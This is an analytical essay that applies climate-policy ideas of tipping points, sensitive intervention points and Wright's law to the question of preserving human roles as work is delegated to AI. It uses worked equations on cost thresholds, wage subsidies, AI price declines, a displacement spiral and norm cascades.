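# Social tipping points and sensitive intervention points as a model for preserving human roles alongside AI

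## Tipping points, feedback loops and sensitive intervention points

Some climate policy researchers look for small interventions that set off large, self-sustaining changes in an economy or a society. Their work raises the question of whether small, well-placed interventions could also keep people in roles that artificial intelligence (AI) could take over. A human role here means a task, decision or duty of oversight that a person carries out with real influence over the result. Delegation means handing an AI system a task or decision that a person would otherwise have kept.

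In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states respond to people partly because they depend on people taking part. They warn that voting, consumer choice and less formal kinds of influence could all weaken as AI replaces human labour and thinking, and that people could gradually lose control without a sudden takeover.

Other scholars dispute this hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is a recent critique. Proponents of the hypothesis have asked for the kind of knowledge that climate researchers look for. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to find the thresholds or tipping points beyond which human influence is in critical danger, and to distinguish uses of AI that add to people's abilities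 from uses that displace their influence.

### From neighbourhoods to climate policy

The idea that a small change can alter a system's character goes back to papers in chemistry and mathematics from the 1880s. The political scientist Morton Grodzins brought the word "tipping" into social science in 1957, in work on American neighbourhoods. Most white families stayed while the number of black families was very small, but left in large numbers once it passed a certain level. In the 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling built on this observation a theory of segregation in which each departure changes the mix of the neighbourhood and so prompts further departures. *Social tipping processes for sustainability* (Winkelmann, Donges and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea on to the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who modelled riots and strikes as the result of individual thresholds for joining in, and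 to Timur Kuran, who described revolutions in similar terms. Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *The Tipping Point* (2000) made the phrase common, and from about 2005 climate scientists used it for ice sheets and ocean currents.

In 2019 Farmer, Hepburn and colleagues, in *Sensitive intervention points in the post-carbon transition*, proposed exploiting such thresholds. They introduced the term sensitive intervention point (SIP) for a place or moment at which a system amplifies a small or moderate intervention into a large effect. Their examples were financial disclosure rules, investment in solar and wind power, political mobilisation and the UK's Climate Change Act.

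By then the term was used loosely. Milkoreit, Hodbod and colleagues (2018), in *Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems scholarship*, searched the scientific literature from 1960 to 2016, read 71 works closely and counted 23 features in the definitions they found. They reduced the most common ones to four conditions: more than one stable state, abrupt change, feedback inside the system that drives the change, and a result that is hard to reverse. They define a tipping point as a threshold where a slight change in some quantity starts a nonlinear process, driven by the system's own feedback, that is bound to end in a qualitatively different and often irreversible state. No social science paper in their set made active use of bifurcation theory, the mathematics of such changes. Several borrowed its vocabulary as a metaphor, which is a reason for care in applying the concept to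 yet another field.

Later definitions vary in strictness. Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (2026), count a change as a tipping point only if it has self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold and persistence. Global Tipping Points' *Key concepts* (2023) also allows tipping points that are gradual or reversible. The strict definition is more useful for a question about human roles, because the worry is that people could lose something and be unable to get it back. Under that definition, a tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system's own feedback moves it to a different state that is hard to reverse.

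### Feedback and hysteresis in one equation

Reinforcing feedback is a loop in which change causes more change in the same direction. For instance, when more people buy electric cars, batteries get cheaper and investors build more charging stations, which brings in more buyers. Balancing feedback is a loop that resists change and returns a system towards its present state. In *Positive tipping points*, Alkemade, Constantino and colleagues (2025) picture the system as a ball in a valley whose walls are formed by balancing feedback. As reinforcing feedback strengthens, the walls get lower, and at the tipping point the ball rolls into the next valley, where new balancing feedback holds it.

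A single equation shows the same thing with numbers. Let x be the share of a population that has adopted something, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everybody), and let a be a number in between. Suppose that x changes at the speed

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − a).

x can rest at 0, a or 1, where its speed is zero. The values 0 and 1 are stable, because x returns to them after a small disturbance. The value a is unstable, like the position of a ball balanced on a ridge. Below a the speed is negative and x falls towards 0, and above a the speed is positive and x rises towards 1. Multiplying out the brackets gives (1 + a)x² − ax − x³, which separates the two kinds of feedback. The positive term reinforces adoption, and the two negative terms hold it back. With a = 0.3, they compare as follows.

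| Adoption x | Reinforcing: 1.3x² | Balancing: 0.3x + x³ | Net speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.013 | 0.031 | −0.018 |
| 0.28 | 0.102 | 0.106 | −0.004 |
| 0.30 | 0.117 | 0.117 | 0 |
| 0.32 | 0.133 | 0.129 | +0.004 |
| 0.60 | 0.468 | 0.396 | +0.072 |
| 1.00 | 1.300 | 1.300 | 0 |

Reinforcing feedback is at work in every row. It wins only above 0.3.

Farmer and colleagues distinguish two ways to intervene. A kick changes the system's current state but not its rules; their example is a temporary subsidy. If x is 0.28 and nobody acts, it falls back to 0. A kick of 0.04 raises x to 0.32, and x then rises to 1 with no further help. It takes about 10 units of time to go from 0.32 to 0.5 and fewer than 6 more to reach 0.9, so an observer who watched only the first stretch might well conclude that the kick had failed.

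A shift changes the rules by which the system develops. Farmer and colleagues cite the move from the rigid Kyoto climate regime to the more flexible Paris Agreement as an example, and they concede that real interventions usually mix kicks and shifts. In the equation, a shift changes a. Suppose that x is 0.28 and a new law lowers a from 0.3 to 0.2. Although x has not changed, it is now above the threshold and begins to climb. This works only because adoption has already begun. If x were 0, it would stay there, because 0 remains stable for every positive value of a.

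If the legislature repeals the law, the outcome depends on whether x has passed the old threshold of 0.30, which takes about 1.1 units of time from 0.28 after the shift. A repeal at x = 0.29 puts the threshold back above x, which then falls to 0, whereas by x = 0.31 a repeal no longer stops x from rising to 1. The same delay can help when a tipping point is unwanted, because a slow system can briefly overshoot its threshold without any change in its long-term behaviour, as Abrams and colleagues note.

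The repeal at 0.31 is an example of hysteresis, in which undoing a cause does not undo its effect because the threshold for reversing the change is different. For a system at rest, the gap between the two thresholds is much wider. A shift alone can dislodge x from 0 only by lowering a below 0, and from 1 only by raising a above 1. When a is between 0 and 1, x can rest at either state, depending on the system's history. The kicks needed also differ in size. With a = 0.3, a kick must exceed 0.3 to move x from 0 to 1, but 0.7 to move it back. Abrams and colleagues describe the same behaviour in lakes. Once fertiliser run-off has turned clear water murky with algae, people typically have to cut the run-off far below the level that made it murky, or dig out the sediment, before the water clears.

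Abrams and colleagues stress that a threshold usually depends on several conditions at once. The Amazon rainforest, for example, may survive the loss of half its trees under one combination of temperature, rainfall and fire, but collapse after losing a fifth under another. A single figure for any system's tipping point is therefore suspect unless it comes with the conditions under which it holds.

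### Delegation as the variable

Now let x be the share of work in some profession or institution that people delegate to AI, from 0 (people do all of it) to 1 (AI systems do all of it). Let a be the share beyond which delegation reinforces itself, perhaps because employers stop training beginners, or because firms that keep people in charge can no longer match their rivals' prices. Whether such loops are strong enough to produce a threshold is an empirical question that the equation cannot settle. If they are, the equation shows how much would depend on timing.

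Preserving human roles means keeping x below a, or raising a. Restoring them once x has passed a means pushing x back below it. With a = 0.3, people who act when x is 0.28 only have to prevent a rise of 0.02, while people who act when x is 0.95 have to reverse 0.65 of all the work against feedback that now pushes x up. A shift can also restore roles if it comes early enough. If a new rule raises a from 0.3 to 0.6 while x is 0.5, delegation declines by itself, but if x is already 0.7, delegation keeps rising under the same rule. Starting from 0.32, x passes 0.6 after about 11.6 units of time, after which this rule no longer works.

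The threshold a can also change. If better and cheaper AI lowers it every year, a level of delegation that was safe becomes unsafe even if nobody delegates more. If a falls to 0, the state in which people do the work is no longer stable, and even the smallest amount of delegation grows. Kicks would then have to continue indefinitely, and only a shift that raised a again would give lasting protection.

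Researchers have begun to build models of this kind for AI. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) proves that its model has two basins, each a set of starting points that lead to the same outcome, with a saddle point between them that acts as a threshold. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) reports a simulation in which human capability, on a scale from 0 to 1, stays above 0.80 while AI capability is below 0.80 and drops to 0.16 once AI capability reaches 0.90. Both results follow from the models' assumptions, so they make a threshold in delegation conceivable but are not evidence that anyone has observed one.

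The share of delegated work is also an imperfect measure of what people stand to lose. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) emphasizes whether people can, through suitable institutions, shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. People can do this without supervising every action. A company could delegate nine tenths of its routine work and keep all of these powers, while another could keep its staff but give them no power to overrule the software. The paper separates the current level of human influence from the probability that people avoid losing influence permanently, and it does not count temporary delegation as permanent loss. In the equation, the level of influence corresponds to the value of x, and the probability depends on whether people still have a practicable way back across a. An institution can therefore score well on current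 influence even as returning across a becomes less practicable.

### Preventing a tipping point and triggering one

Milkoreit and colleagues observed that scholars of societies and ecosystems who write about "regime shifts", such as the collapse of a lake's plant life, mostly regard them as something to prevent, while those who write about "transformations" mostly regard them as something to pursue. Earth scientists who study ice sheets also treat tipping as something to prevent. In most climate work on social systems, including the SIP literature, the aim is to bring about change that gets societies out of fossil fuels. Alkemade and colleagues write of "positive" tipping points and acknowledge that the adjective is a value judgement.

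To trigger a tipping point, Alkemade and colleagues recommend weakening balancing feedback, strengthening reinforcing feedback and making the new option the cheapest and most convenient. Anyone who wants to preserve human roles has to do the reverse, strengthening balancing feedback and weakening reinforcing feedback. Climate researchers list obstacles to change such as subsidies for the old technology, the inconvenience of switching and lobbying by established companies. Formally, these obstacles have the same function as the forces that would keep people in their roles.

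The climate evidence is awkward to use here because the people it documents holding a social system in place are often opponents of the transition. In *Sensitive intervention points*, Mealy, Barbrook-Johnson and colleagues (2023) describe how fossil fuel companies lobbied politicians, paid for misinformation and supported think tanks that deny climate change, and they call these tactics particularly effective. So determined incumbents can delay a transition, but the example is little evidence of whether honest and publicly acceptable means would work as well. Resistance also did not hold everywhere. Alkemade and colleagues estimate that the Norwegian car market tipped towards electric cars around 2012, and the change there has since become nearly complete.

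Preventing a change is also harder than triggering one in one respect, because prevention has to succeed every time, while a trigger needs to succeed only once. If x rests near 0.28 and the threshold is at 0.3, a chance disturbance of 0.03 (such as a strike or a sudden fall in the price of AI) is enough to push it over. Abrams and colleagues call this noise-induced tipping. They also describe rate-induced tipping, in which a system tips because conditions change faster than it can adapt, though it would have withstood a slower change of the same size. If delegation works like this, a policy that only slows the spread of AI through a profession could decide the final outcome.

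However, a campaign to preserve human roles has an advantage that climate campaigners lack, because existing habits, laws and training systems already favour the people who hold those roles. The campaign has to maintain these arrangements, while campaigners for a new technology have to overcome arrangements like them.

### Three kinds of sensitive intervention point

Farmer and colleagues treated kicks and shifts as two types of SIP. Mealy and colleagues later treated kicks and shifts as ways of intervening, and SIPs as the points where an intervention has the most effect. They name three kinds of SIP: thresholds, critical nodes in networks, and critical moments.

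The equation describes a threshold. Typical examples are the price at which clean power undercuts fossil fuel, and critical mass, the share of a group that must adopt a behaviour before the rest follow without further pressure. An intervention takes little effort when the system is already close to the threshold, and is nearly useless when it is far away. For human roles, being close to a threshold is also a danger, since a small push towards AI would have a large effect too.

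Critical nodes are people, firms or technologies on which many others depend. Networks with a few such hubs cope quite well when random members fail but are vulnerable when a hub is disrupted. Mealy and colleagues collect evidence from several fields. Vaccinating the most connected people limits an epidemic better than vaccinating at random. After the financial crisis of 2007–8, regulators imposed higher capital requirements on the banks whose failure would bring down others. A study of household energy found that a programme that used people's social ties improved energy savings by 47 per cent in its first month. By analogy, a large employer, a professional body or a dominant supplier of office software might determine for thousands of workplaces whether a person reviews what an AI system produces. Such influence can also work against human roles, since a supplier that makes human review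 the default setting in one version of its software can remove it in the next.

Critical moments are periods in which a system is open to changes that would normally fail. Mealy and colleagues say that shifts are usually possible only at such times, and cite the political circumstances that produced the UK Climate Change Act. They also cite the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments spent trillions of dollars on recovery but only a relatively small fraction on green measures, and Russia's war on Ukraine, which gave European countries a strong reason to move to renewable energy, though some burned more coal in the short term. A crisis makes change possible but does not determine what the change will be. A serious accident with an AI system could give legislators the votes for mandatory human oversight, while a recession could give employers a reason to cut the staff who provide it. In both cases,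 people who already have a proposal are better placed to influence the outcome.

### Reinforcing feedback without a tipping point

Mealy and colleagues warn against inferring from a reinforcing loop that a tipping point is near. Every tipping point requires reinforcing feedback, but many reinforcing loops never produce a tipping point. Their examples are the growth of world population and of the number of Facebook users, where growth led to further growth but there was no threshold to cross.

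One reason is that the feedback may be too weak. Abrams and colleagues measure its strength by the loop gain g, the factor by which a small change is multiplied each time it passes round the loop. If g is 0.5, an initial change of 1 adds 0.5, then 0.25, and so on, and the total approaches 2. The change propels itself only when g exceeds 1, because each round then adds more than the one before.

Strong feedback can also occur without a threshold. Removing the factor (x − a) from the earlier equation leaves dx/dt = x(1 − x), which gives the ordinary S-shaped growth curve. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at 1, much as it does after a tipping point, but here it gets there from any starting value above 0. A kick from 0.28 to 0.32, which decided the outcome in the model with a threshold, now brings the same outcome forward by about 0.19 units of time. Abrams and colleagues place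 smartphones in this general category. The spread of smartphones involved network feedback and lock-in but lacked the sharp threshold of a real tipping process.

Rapid growth in the use of AI is therefore weak evidence that a tipping point exists, and whether one exists matters a good deal for policy. If delegation follows the plain S-shaped curve, there is no threshold a below which human roles persist without intervention. People could still hold x at 0.3 by applying a constant opposing force, such as a tax or staffing rule that subtracts 0.7x from the speed of growth, but x would start to climb again as soon as they stopped. The same force would also work later, bringing x down from 0.9 to 0.3, because a system without a threshold has no hysteresis. Small early interventions therefore matter less than they would if there were a tipping point, and late ones matter more, although a late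 one has to be large and permanent.

Farmer and colleagues raise a possibility for climate policy that lies between these two cases. They ask what shift might create a threshold in a system that has none. For human roles, that would mean looking for a rule under which human work begins to sustain itself, for instance because each person who keeps a skill makes it easier for others to learn it.

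## Cost thresholds in clean energy and in the replacement of human work

A buyer who compares only prices will switch to a new technology as soon as it becomes cheaper than the old one. Price is therefore an obvious place to look for a threshold, and Alkemade and colleagues note that work on positive tipping points has directed much of its research, policy design and capital toward technologies. An employer choosing between a person and an AI system makes a similar comparison, with the person as the established option and AI as the new one whose price falls.

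### Wright's law

Producers usually make a good more cheaply as they gain experience with it. Wright's law is the observation that the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output (the total number of units ever made) doubles:

cost = c₀(Q/Q₀)^(−b).

Here c₀ is the cost when cumulative output is Q₀, Q is cumulative output at a later time, and b measures how fast the cost falls as output grows. If each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by 20 per cent, then 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32.

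Suppose that a challenger costs 150 a unit and the incumbent costs 100. The challenger reaches parity when (Q/Q₀)^(−b) = 100/150, or Q/Q₀ = 1.5^(1/b). Producers therefore have to raise cumulative output to about 3.5 times its present level, a little less than two doublings. Buyers who look only at price will not buy those units unless someone else covers the difference. This subsidy starts at 50 a unit, averages about 18, and falls to zero at parity, when it can stop. Ignoring interest, buyers have saved as much as the subsidy cost by the time cumulative output reaches about 7.3 times its starting level.

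The result is sensitive to the learning rate. If the cost fell by 10 per cent per doubling, the challenger would need about 14 times its present cumulative output. Alkemade and colleagues report that costs fall faster for modular products that factories can mass-produce, such as solar panels and batteries, than for complex, customised ones, such as nuclear power plants.

Wright's law creates a threshold because sales lower the cost and a lower cost brings more sales, a loop that never starts without early support. Farmer and colleagues point out that an investor who cares only about present cost will always choose the cheap incumbent, so the economy can get stuck with it even if the challenger would be cheaper in the long run. A temporary subsidy is a kick that brings the challenger to cost parity. The effect lasts after the subsidy ends because producers keep what they have learned.

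All this assumes that output causes the fall in cost. If cumulative output grows at a steady rate, a cost that falls simply with time follows exactly the same curve. If time is the cause, a subsidy would buy expensive units without making later ones cheaper. Comparing technologies helps to separate the two explanations but does not settle the question.

### Solar power and Norwegian electric cars

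Farmer and colleagues reported in 2019 that the real cost of solar modules had fallen more than 6,000-fold since 1956. From 1990 it fell by 10 per cent a year while deployment grew by 26 per cent a year. If cumulative output grew as fast as deployment, the cost fell by just over a quarter each time output doubled. The real costs of coal, oil and gas changed little over more than a century, despite far greater investment and subsidies, and nuclear power cost at least as much as it had sixty years earlier. Farmer and colleagues conclude that governments should concentrate support on the technologies that respond to it, because if money is spread too widely, no technology makes much progress.

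In 2019 Farmer and colleagues judged solar and wind power to be at or near the point of competing with the cheapest alternatives. By 2025 Alkemade and colleagues considered both to have passed a global tipping point. Installed solar capacity was doubling every three years, although China accounted for 65 per cent of the capacity added worldwide in 2024. Doubling every three years means growing by 26 per cent a year, the same rate that Farmer and colleagues gave for the decades before parity. The growth rate alone therefore does not show that solar power crossed a threshold. At parity, less of the growth should depend on subsidies.

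Alkemade and colleagues date Norway's tipping point for electric cars to about 2012. The state lowered the threshold for buyers by subsidising purchases and by giving electric cars privileges, such as access to carpool lanes, that made them worth more at any given price. Batteries were also getting better and cheaper around the world, but Norway is a small market with no car manufacturers, so its buyers can have contributed little to this. The reinforcing feedback in Norway would have come mainly from charging stations and from drivers who saw their neighbours switch.

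Alkemade and colleagues compare the present market share of electric cars in the UK with Norway's in about 2015. They caution that Norway generates almost all its electricity from hydropower and has no car industry of its own, so a similar market share does not mean the UK is as close to a transition as Norway was then. Statistical warning signals are another way to judge how close a car market is to a transition.

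Cost parity is often not enough, because two products at the same price may not be equally useful. A solar panel produces nothing at night, which is why Farmer and colleagues call energy storage essential. An electric car at the price of a petrol car is still a poor purchase for someone who has nowhere to charge it. People who already own a working petrol car also compare the full price of a new car with only the running costs of the old one, so parity can change new sales long before it changes the mix of cars on the road. People who lose by the change may also resist it, and partly for this reason Alkemade and colleagues suggest retraining oil and gas workers and compensating farmers.

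### When a person is the incumbent

Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, apply a cost threshold to a single task inside an organisation. In their model, an organisation that wants the lowest cost after allowing for risk gives the task to AI if and only if

C′ + λR′ < C + λR.

C is the cost of the person and C′ the cost of the AI system, R and R′ are their respective risks, and λ is the weight the organisation gives to risk. The risks of AI include unreliable output, legal liability and damage to the organisation's reputation. An AI system can therefore cost less than a person and still not replace anyone, for instance in a profession where licensing law restricts what software may decide.

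The model is theoretical and assumes that an AI system's cost rises with its capability no faster than a person's pay rises with skill. Skill may therefore not protect people. When an AI system can do a task, the model puts the most skilled workers at greatest risk because they cost the most to employ. Banerjee and Singh say that whether this holds for a real job depends on the task.

When the inequality holds, the whole task passes from the person to the AI system at once. Banerjee and Singh attribute this abruptness to linear costs and an unconstrained choice. If costs are nonlinear or the organisation faces further constraints, the best arrangement can be a mix of human and AI work that changes gradually.

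Suppose, for example, that a task costs 40 when a person does it and 12 when an AI system does it and a person reviews the output. Each error the reviewer misses costs another 1,000. If the rate of missed errors is e, the AI option costs 12 + 1,000e. That is 62 when e is 5 per cent and 22 when e is 1 per cent. The two options cost the same when e is 2.8 per cent.

Even with linear costs, a firm with many tasks need not switch them all at once. If the harm from an error ranges evenly from 0 to 2,000 across its tasks, AI is cheaper for 14 per cent of them when e is 10 per cent, for half when e is 2.8 per cent, and for all when e is 1.4 per cent. The firm's total delegation therefore rises smoothly as e falls, even though each task switches abruptly.

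A cost switch is also not a tipping point by itself. Nothing in the rule creates feedback, and if the error rate rose from 2.7 to 2.9 per cent, the firm would return the task to the person. Banerjee and Singh derive a result they call the irreversibility of automation, but it follows from assuming that human costs and outside constraints stay fixed, AI costs only fall, and the cost of switching is negligible. Real employers have to pay to switch. If moving to AI costs the equivalent of 5 a task, and rehiring and retraining people costs 10, the firm moves to AI when errors fall below 2.3 per cent and moves back only when they exceed 3.8 per cent. Between those rates, it keeps whichever arrangement it already has, which is a modest form of hysteresis.

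After the switch at 2.8 per cent, a person still reviews the AI's work. Suppose that review accounts for 10 of the 12 and catches two thirds of the errors. Let u be the error rate before review. AI then costs 12 + 1,000u/3 with review and 2 + 1,000u without it. A person does the task as long as u is above 8.4 per cent. Between 8.4 and 1.5 per cent, AI does it and a person reviews the result. Below 1.5 per cent, review costs more than it saves, and an employer who looks only at these costs will drop it. The range in which review is worthwhile would be narrower if reviewers lost the skill to notice errors. A legal minimum of human work could keep reviewers in place, but Banerjee and Singh show that when AI is cheaper than every available person, a cost-minimising employer keeps human work at exactly the minimum.

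### Whether the effect of a wage subsidy can last

Suppose the government pays employers 20 for each task a person does. The person now costs the employer 20, and AI becomes cheaper only when its error rate falls below 0.8 per cent. If the error rate halves every year, the subsidy delays the switch by about 1.8 years. If the government ends the subsidy when the error rate is already below 2.8 per cent, the employer switches immediately. Only a subsidy of more than 28 would keep the person cheaper than an AI system that made no errors.

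The wage subsidy is a kick, like the early support for solar power. A solar subsidy can stop at cost parity because producing the subsidized units makes later ones cheaper. The wage subsidy, however, has to be paid again for every task, and it leaves the underlying cost at 40. Its effect can last after the payments end only if human work also has increasing returns, meaning that employing more people makes each of them cheaper or more productive.

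Such returns could arise in several places. A training programme's costs depend little on the number of trainees, so each trainee costs less when many employers recruit. Beginners, some of whom later become experts, learn on simple tasks, which are often the first that a firm could delegate to AI. Members of an established team can check each other's work and cover for absences. In a town with many specialists, an employer can fill a vacancy quickly, and a specialist who loses a job has less reason to leave.

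A training programme is the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose the person's cost of 40 per task consists of 30 in pay and 10 towards a programme that costs 100,000 a year and supports 10,000 tasks. If employers delegate three quarters of the tasks, the programme's cost is spread over the remaining 2,500, which raises its share to 40 per task and the person's total cost to 70. Delegation has made people more expensive, which encourages further delegation. This gives a concrete meaning to the threshold a in the earlier equation, the share of delegated work beyond which delegation reinforces itself.

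| AI error rate | AI cost per task | Tasks at which people cost the same | Threshold a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62 | 3,125 | 0.69 |
| 4% | 52 | 4,545 | 0.55 |
| 3% | 42 | 8,333 | 0.17 |
| 2.8% | 40 | 10,000 | 0 |

At an error rate of 4 per cent, both outcomes can sustain themselves. People cost 40 if they do all the work, which is less than the AI's 52, but they cost 70 if they do a quarter of it. A temporary subsidy can therefore have a permanent effect. A payment of 20 reduces the employer's cost from 70 to 50, so work begins to return to people, and the government can stop paying once they do more than 4,545 tasks.

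The effect still depends on AI not improving much further. At 3 per cent the threshold falls to 0.17, so delegating a fifth of the work would be enough to trigger delegation of the rest. Below 2.8 per cent, people lose the work even with a full training programme. Increasing returns can therefore make the effect of a wage subsidy last, but only while AI's cost stays within a certain range.

The sizes of these returns are invented, and the case for a temporary subsidy depends on the real ones. Banerjee and Singh's model does not supply them, because a worker's cost in the model depends on skill and the organisation's structure but not on how many other people do the same work. A related effect does appear in one version, where a person and an AI system compete for a task and investment can improve either. The return on that investment is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability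 that the organisation chooses the person. This product is 0.25 in an even contest and 0.09 when p is 0.1, so a worker who has fallen far behind has about a third as much incentive to retrain. The incentive to improve the AI system shrinks by the same factor.

### The price of AI

Estimates of how fast AI has become cheaper differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures the cost of running a model through a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems, by multiplying the number of tokens used (fragments of text that the model reads and writes) by the lowest available price per token. Its main analysis includes only models that no earlier model beat on both score and cost. Among these models, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025 on tests of knowledge and reasoning, mathematics and software engineering,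 though the software estimate rests on just 21 data points. Across all models, the decline was slower by almost a factor of two.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used list prices and 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate that the price per token at a constant level of capability fell by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent. An index that follows the price of each existing model fell by only 7 per cent a year, because most of the improvement comes when a better model enters the market at a similar price. Half of the decline occurred in February and September 2025, and Zhu finds no decline from January to July 2026. Leaving out six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data lowers the estimated rate of decline but hardly changes the ranking of models.

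A fall of 40 per cent a year is a factor of about 1.7, far below Gundlach and colleagues' 5 to 10. Growth in the number of tokens per task cannot explain the gap, because it makes completed work more expensive relative to tokens, and Gundlach and colleagues, who count tokens per task, find the faster decline. Part of the difference comes from the choice of models, since Gundlach and colleagues track the best-value models and Zhu averages over the market. But when Zhu looks only at the cheapest model above a given level of capability, the price falls by only 37 or 57 per cent a year, depending on the level. The periods studied overlap for less than a year, so a faster decline in the earlier period could account for some of the rest.

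Employers pay for completed tasks, and the evidence that the price per task is falling is weaker. Zhu's data do not show a fall in the quality-adjusted price per task, and the current version of the paper withdraws an earlier per-task result. One reason is that Artificial Analysis, the company that supplied the token counts, measured them only once, in the summer of 2026. Zhu also cites Emberson and Roodman of the research organisation Epoch AI, who estimate a much faster fall in the cost of completing tasks, about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models on their cost frontier, so they cannot be used to test that figure. The evidence for a steep fall in the price of a fixed level of performance therefore comes from benchmarks, which leave out much of what an employer pays for.

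The worked case suggests that this disagreement matters less for jobs than it might seem. Only 2 of the AI option's 12 pays for running the model. If that falls by 40 per cent, the error rate below which AI replaces the person rises from 2.8 to 2.88 per cent. If it falls tenfold, the threshold rises to 2.98 per cent. When the model is already cheap, errors and review determine the outcome. But Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the most capable models has risen by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models are larger and reason at greater length. If a task needed such a model and running it cost 20, AI would replace the person only if its error rate fell below 1 per cent.

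None of these price series tests Wright's law, because they plot prices against time, not cumulative use. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a decline of about threefold a year to better algorithms, after allowing for cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Wider use can also lower costs by spreading the expense of training a model. In Banerjee and Singh's model, a training cost of 10 million adds 10,000 to each of 1,000 deployments but only 100 to each of 100,000. This is a reinforcing feedback across the whole economy. A single profession has little influence on it, much as Norwegian drivers had little influence on battery prices, so its members cannot keep AI expensive by declining to use it.

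### The displacement spiral

Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, describes a loop that no single employer would notice. Firms replace workers with AI to save money. Workers as a group then earn less and spend less, so other firms sell less and come under pressure to cut their own costs, which they do by replacing more workers. Chen calls this the displacement spiral and writes it as

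ds/dt = −d·f − βπ + ρ.

The variable s is labour's share of national income. The term d·f is direct replacement, where f depends on AI's capability and cost, and d is the fraction of automatable tasks that firms have automated. The variable π is how far demand falls short of what firms expected, and β is how strongly firms respond to that shortfall by automating more. The last term, ρ, is the rate at which the economy creates new tasks for people.

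Chen distinguishes three outcomes. If new tasks appear faster than AI takes over old ones, labour's share does not fall. If they appear more slowly, but AI capability grows at less than a critical rate, labour's share declines and settles at a lower level. Above the critical rate, the loop outweighs the new tasks, and labour's share falls towards zero unless the government intervenes. Faster creation of new tasks raises the critical rate.

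The algebra behind that critical rate is unreliable. Chen's formula and parameter values give a rate of about 44 per cent a year before counting any new tasks, yet the paper uses 40 per cent growth as an example of the explosive outcome. In the proof, faster direct replacement makes labour's share more stable, which contradicts the accompanying text. The loop is plausible, but the paper does not establish its threshold.

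The strength of the loop depends on how much of their income workers and owners of capital spend. Chen assumes that workers spend 85 per cent and owners 15 per cent. If labour's share of income drops from 56 to 46 per cent, consumption then falls by 7 per cent of total income. Chen acknowledges that estimates for owners are higher, at 30 to 40 per cent. At 35 per cent, consumption would fall by 5 per cent of total income. Other forces work against the spiral. AI may lower consumer prices, and falling wages make people cheaper to employ. In the worked case, cutting the person's cost from 40 to 30 moves the switching point from 2.8 to 1.8 per cent, which keeps the person in work at lower pay.

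Chen offers the model as a stress test, not a forecast. In 2,000 simulations with varying parameters, the typical run is benign because new tasks absorb the displaced work. About 14 per cent of runs produce a shortfall in demand of more than 30 per cent. The 14 per cent figure reflects the parameter ranges Chen chose and is not an observed frequency.

Chen's data on 22 groups of American occupations offer little support for a spiral. Wages grew more slowly in the occupations most exposed to AI between 2019 and 2023, but this was already true between 2015 and 2019. The additional slowdown is not statistically significant, and exposure has no clear relation to employment. Chen rates the self-reinforcing part of the mechanism as speculative. Chen also warns that displacement may begin with a hiring freeze, which is hard to see because it consists of jobs that are never created. A freeze would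 affect beginners first, weakening the training pipelines on which increasing returns in human work might depend. It might not show up in data on wages and total employment for years.

In the simulations, large, prompt government transfers keep labour's share above 40 per cent. Transfers can support spending, but they do not by themselves give people tasks to do or decisions to make. New tasks might. Chen cites research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which found that new tasks have historically created roughly as much work as automation removed, but assumes that this process has diminishing returns. If AI capability grows by 20 per cent a year for a decade, it increases about sevenfold in the model, while the rate at which new tasks appear only doubles.

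Some of Chen's examples of new tasks, such as overseeing AI systems and verifying their output, are human roles in the full sense if the people who do them can change the result. They are also subject to the same cost comparison as the work they replace. In the worked case, checking the AI's output was such a task, and it cost more than it saved once the AI's error rate fell below 1.5 per cent.

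## Norm cascades and the size of the minority that starts them

Whether a person or an AI system does a task depends only partly on cost. An employee may avoid AI because colleagues look down on it, or take it up because everyone else has. Both are responses to a social norm, a behaviour that people prefer to follow as long as they expect most others to follow it and to think that everyone should. Because each person's choice depends on what others choose, a norm can last for decades and then collapse quickly, and a small group may be able to bring it down.

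### Thresholds in a crowd

Mark Granovetter's model of a riot gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. Suppose that 100 people have the thresholds 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window unprompted, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. Now suppose that the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51, so a survey of attitudes would hardly distinguish the two crowds.

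In the second crowd, an agitator who talks any one other person into rioting sets off the remaining 98. A holdout can matter almost as much. If the person with threshold 10 in the first crowd refuses to riot, the riot stops at ten people, because the person with threshold 11 never sees eleven others rioting. Both results depend on thresholds spaced so evenly that each new rioter is needed to trigger the next. In most populations one person will rarely decide the outcome, so what matters is how large a group is needed to change it.

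Timur Kuran, in his work on revolutions, adds that people often hide what they want. Suppose 70 of a firm's 100 employees dislike a practice, but each will object only after 20 colleagues have. Nobody objects, and each of the 70 may conclude that the others are content. If 20 of them speak up for any reason, the other 50 follow. But somebody has to go first, and *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* notes that early movers often suffer for it even when many people share their reasons for wanting change.

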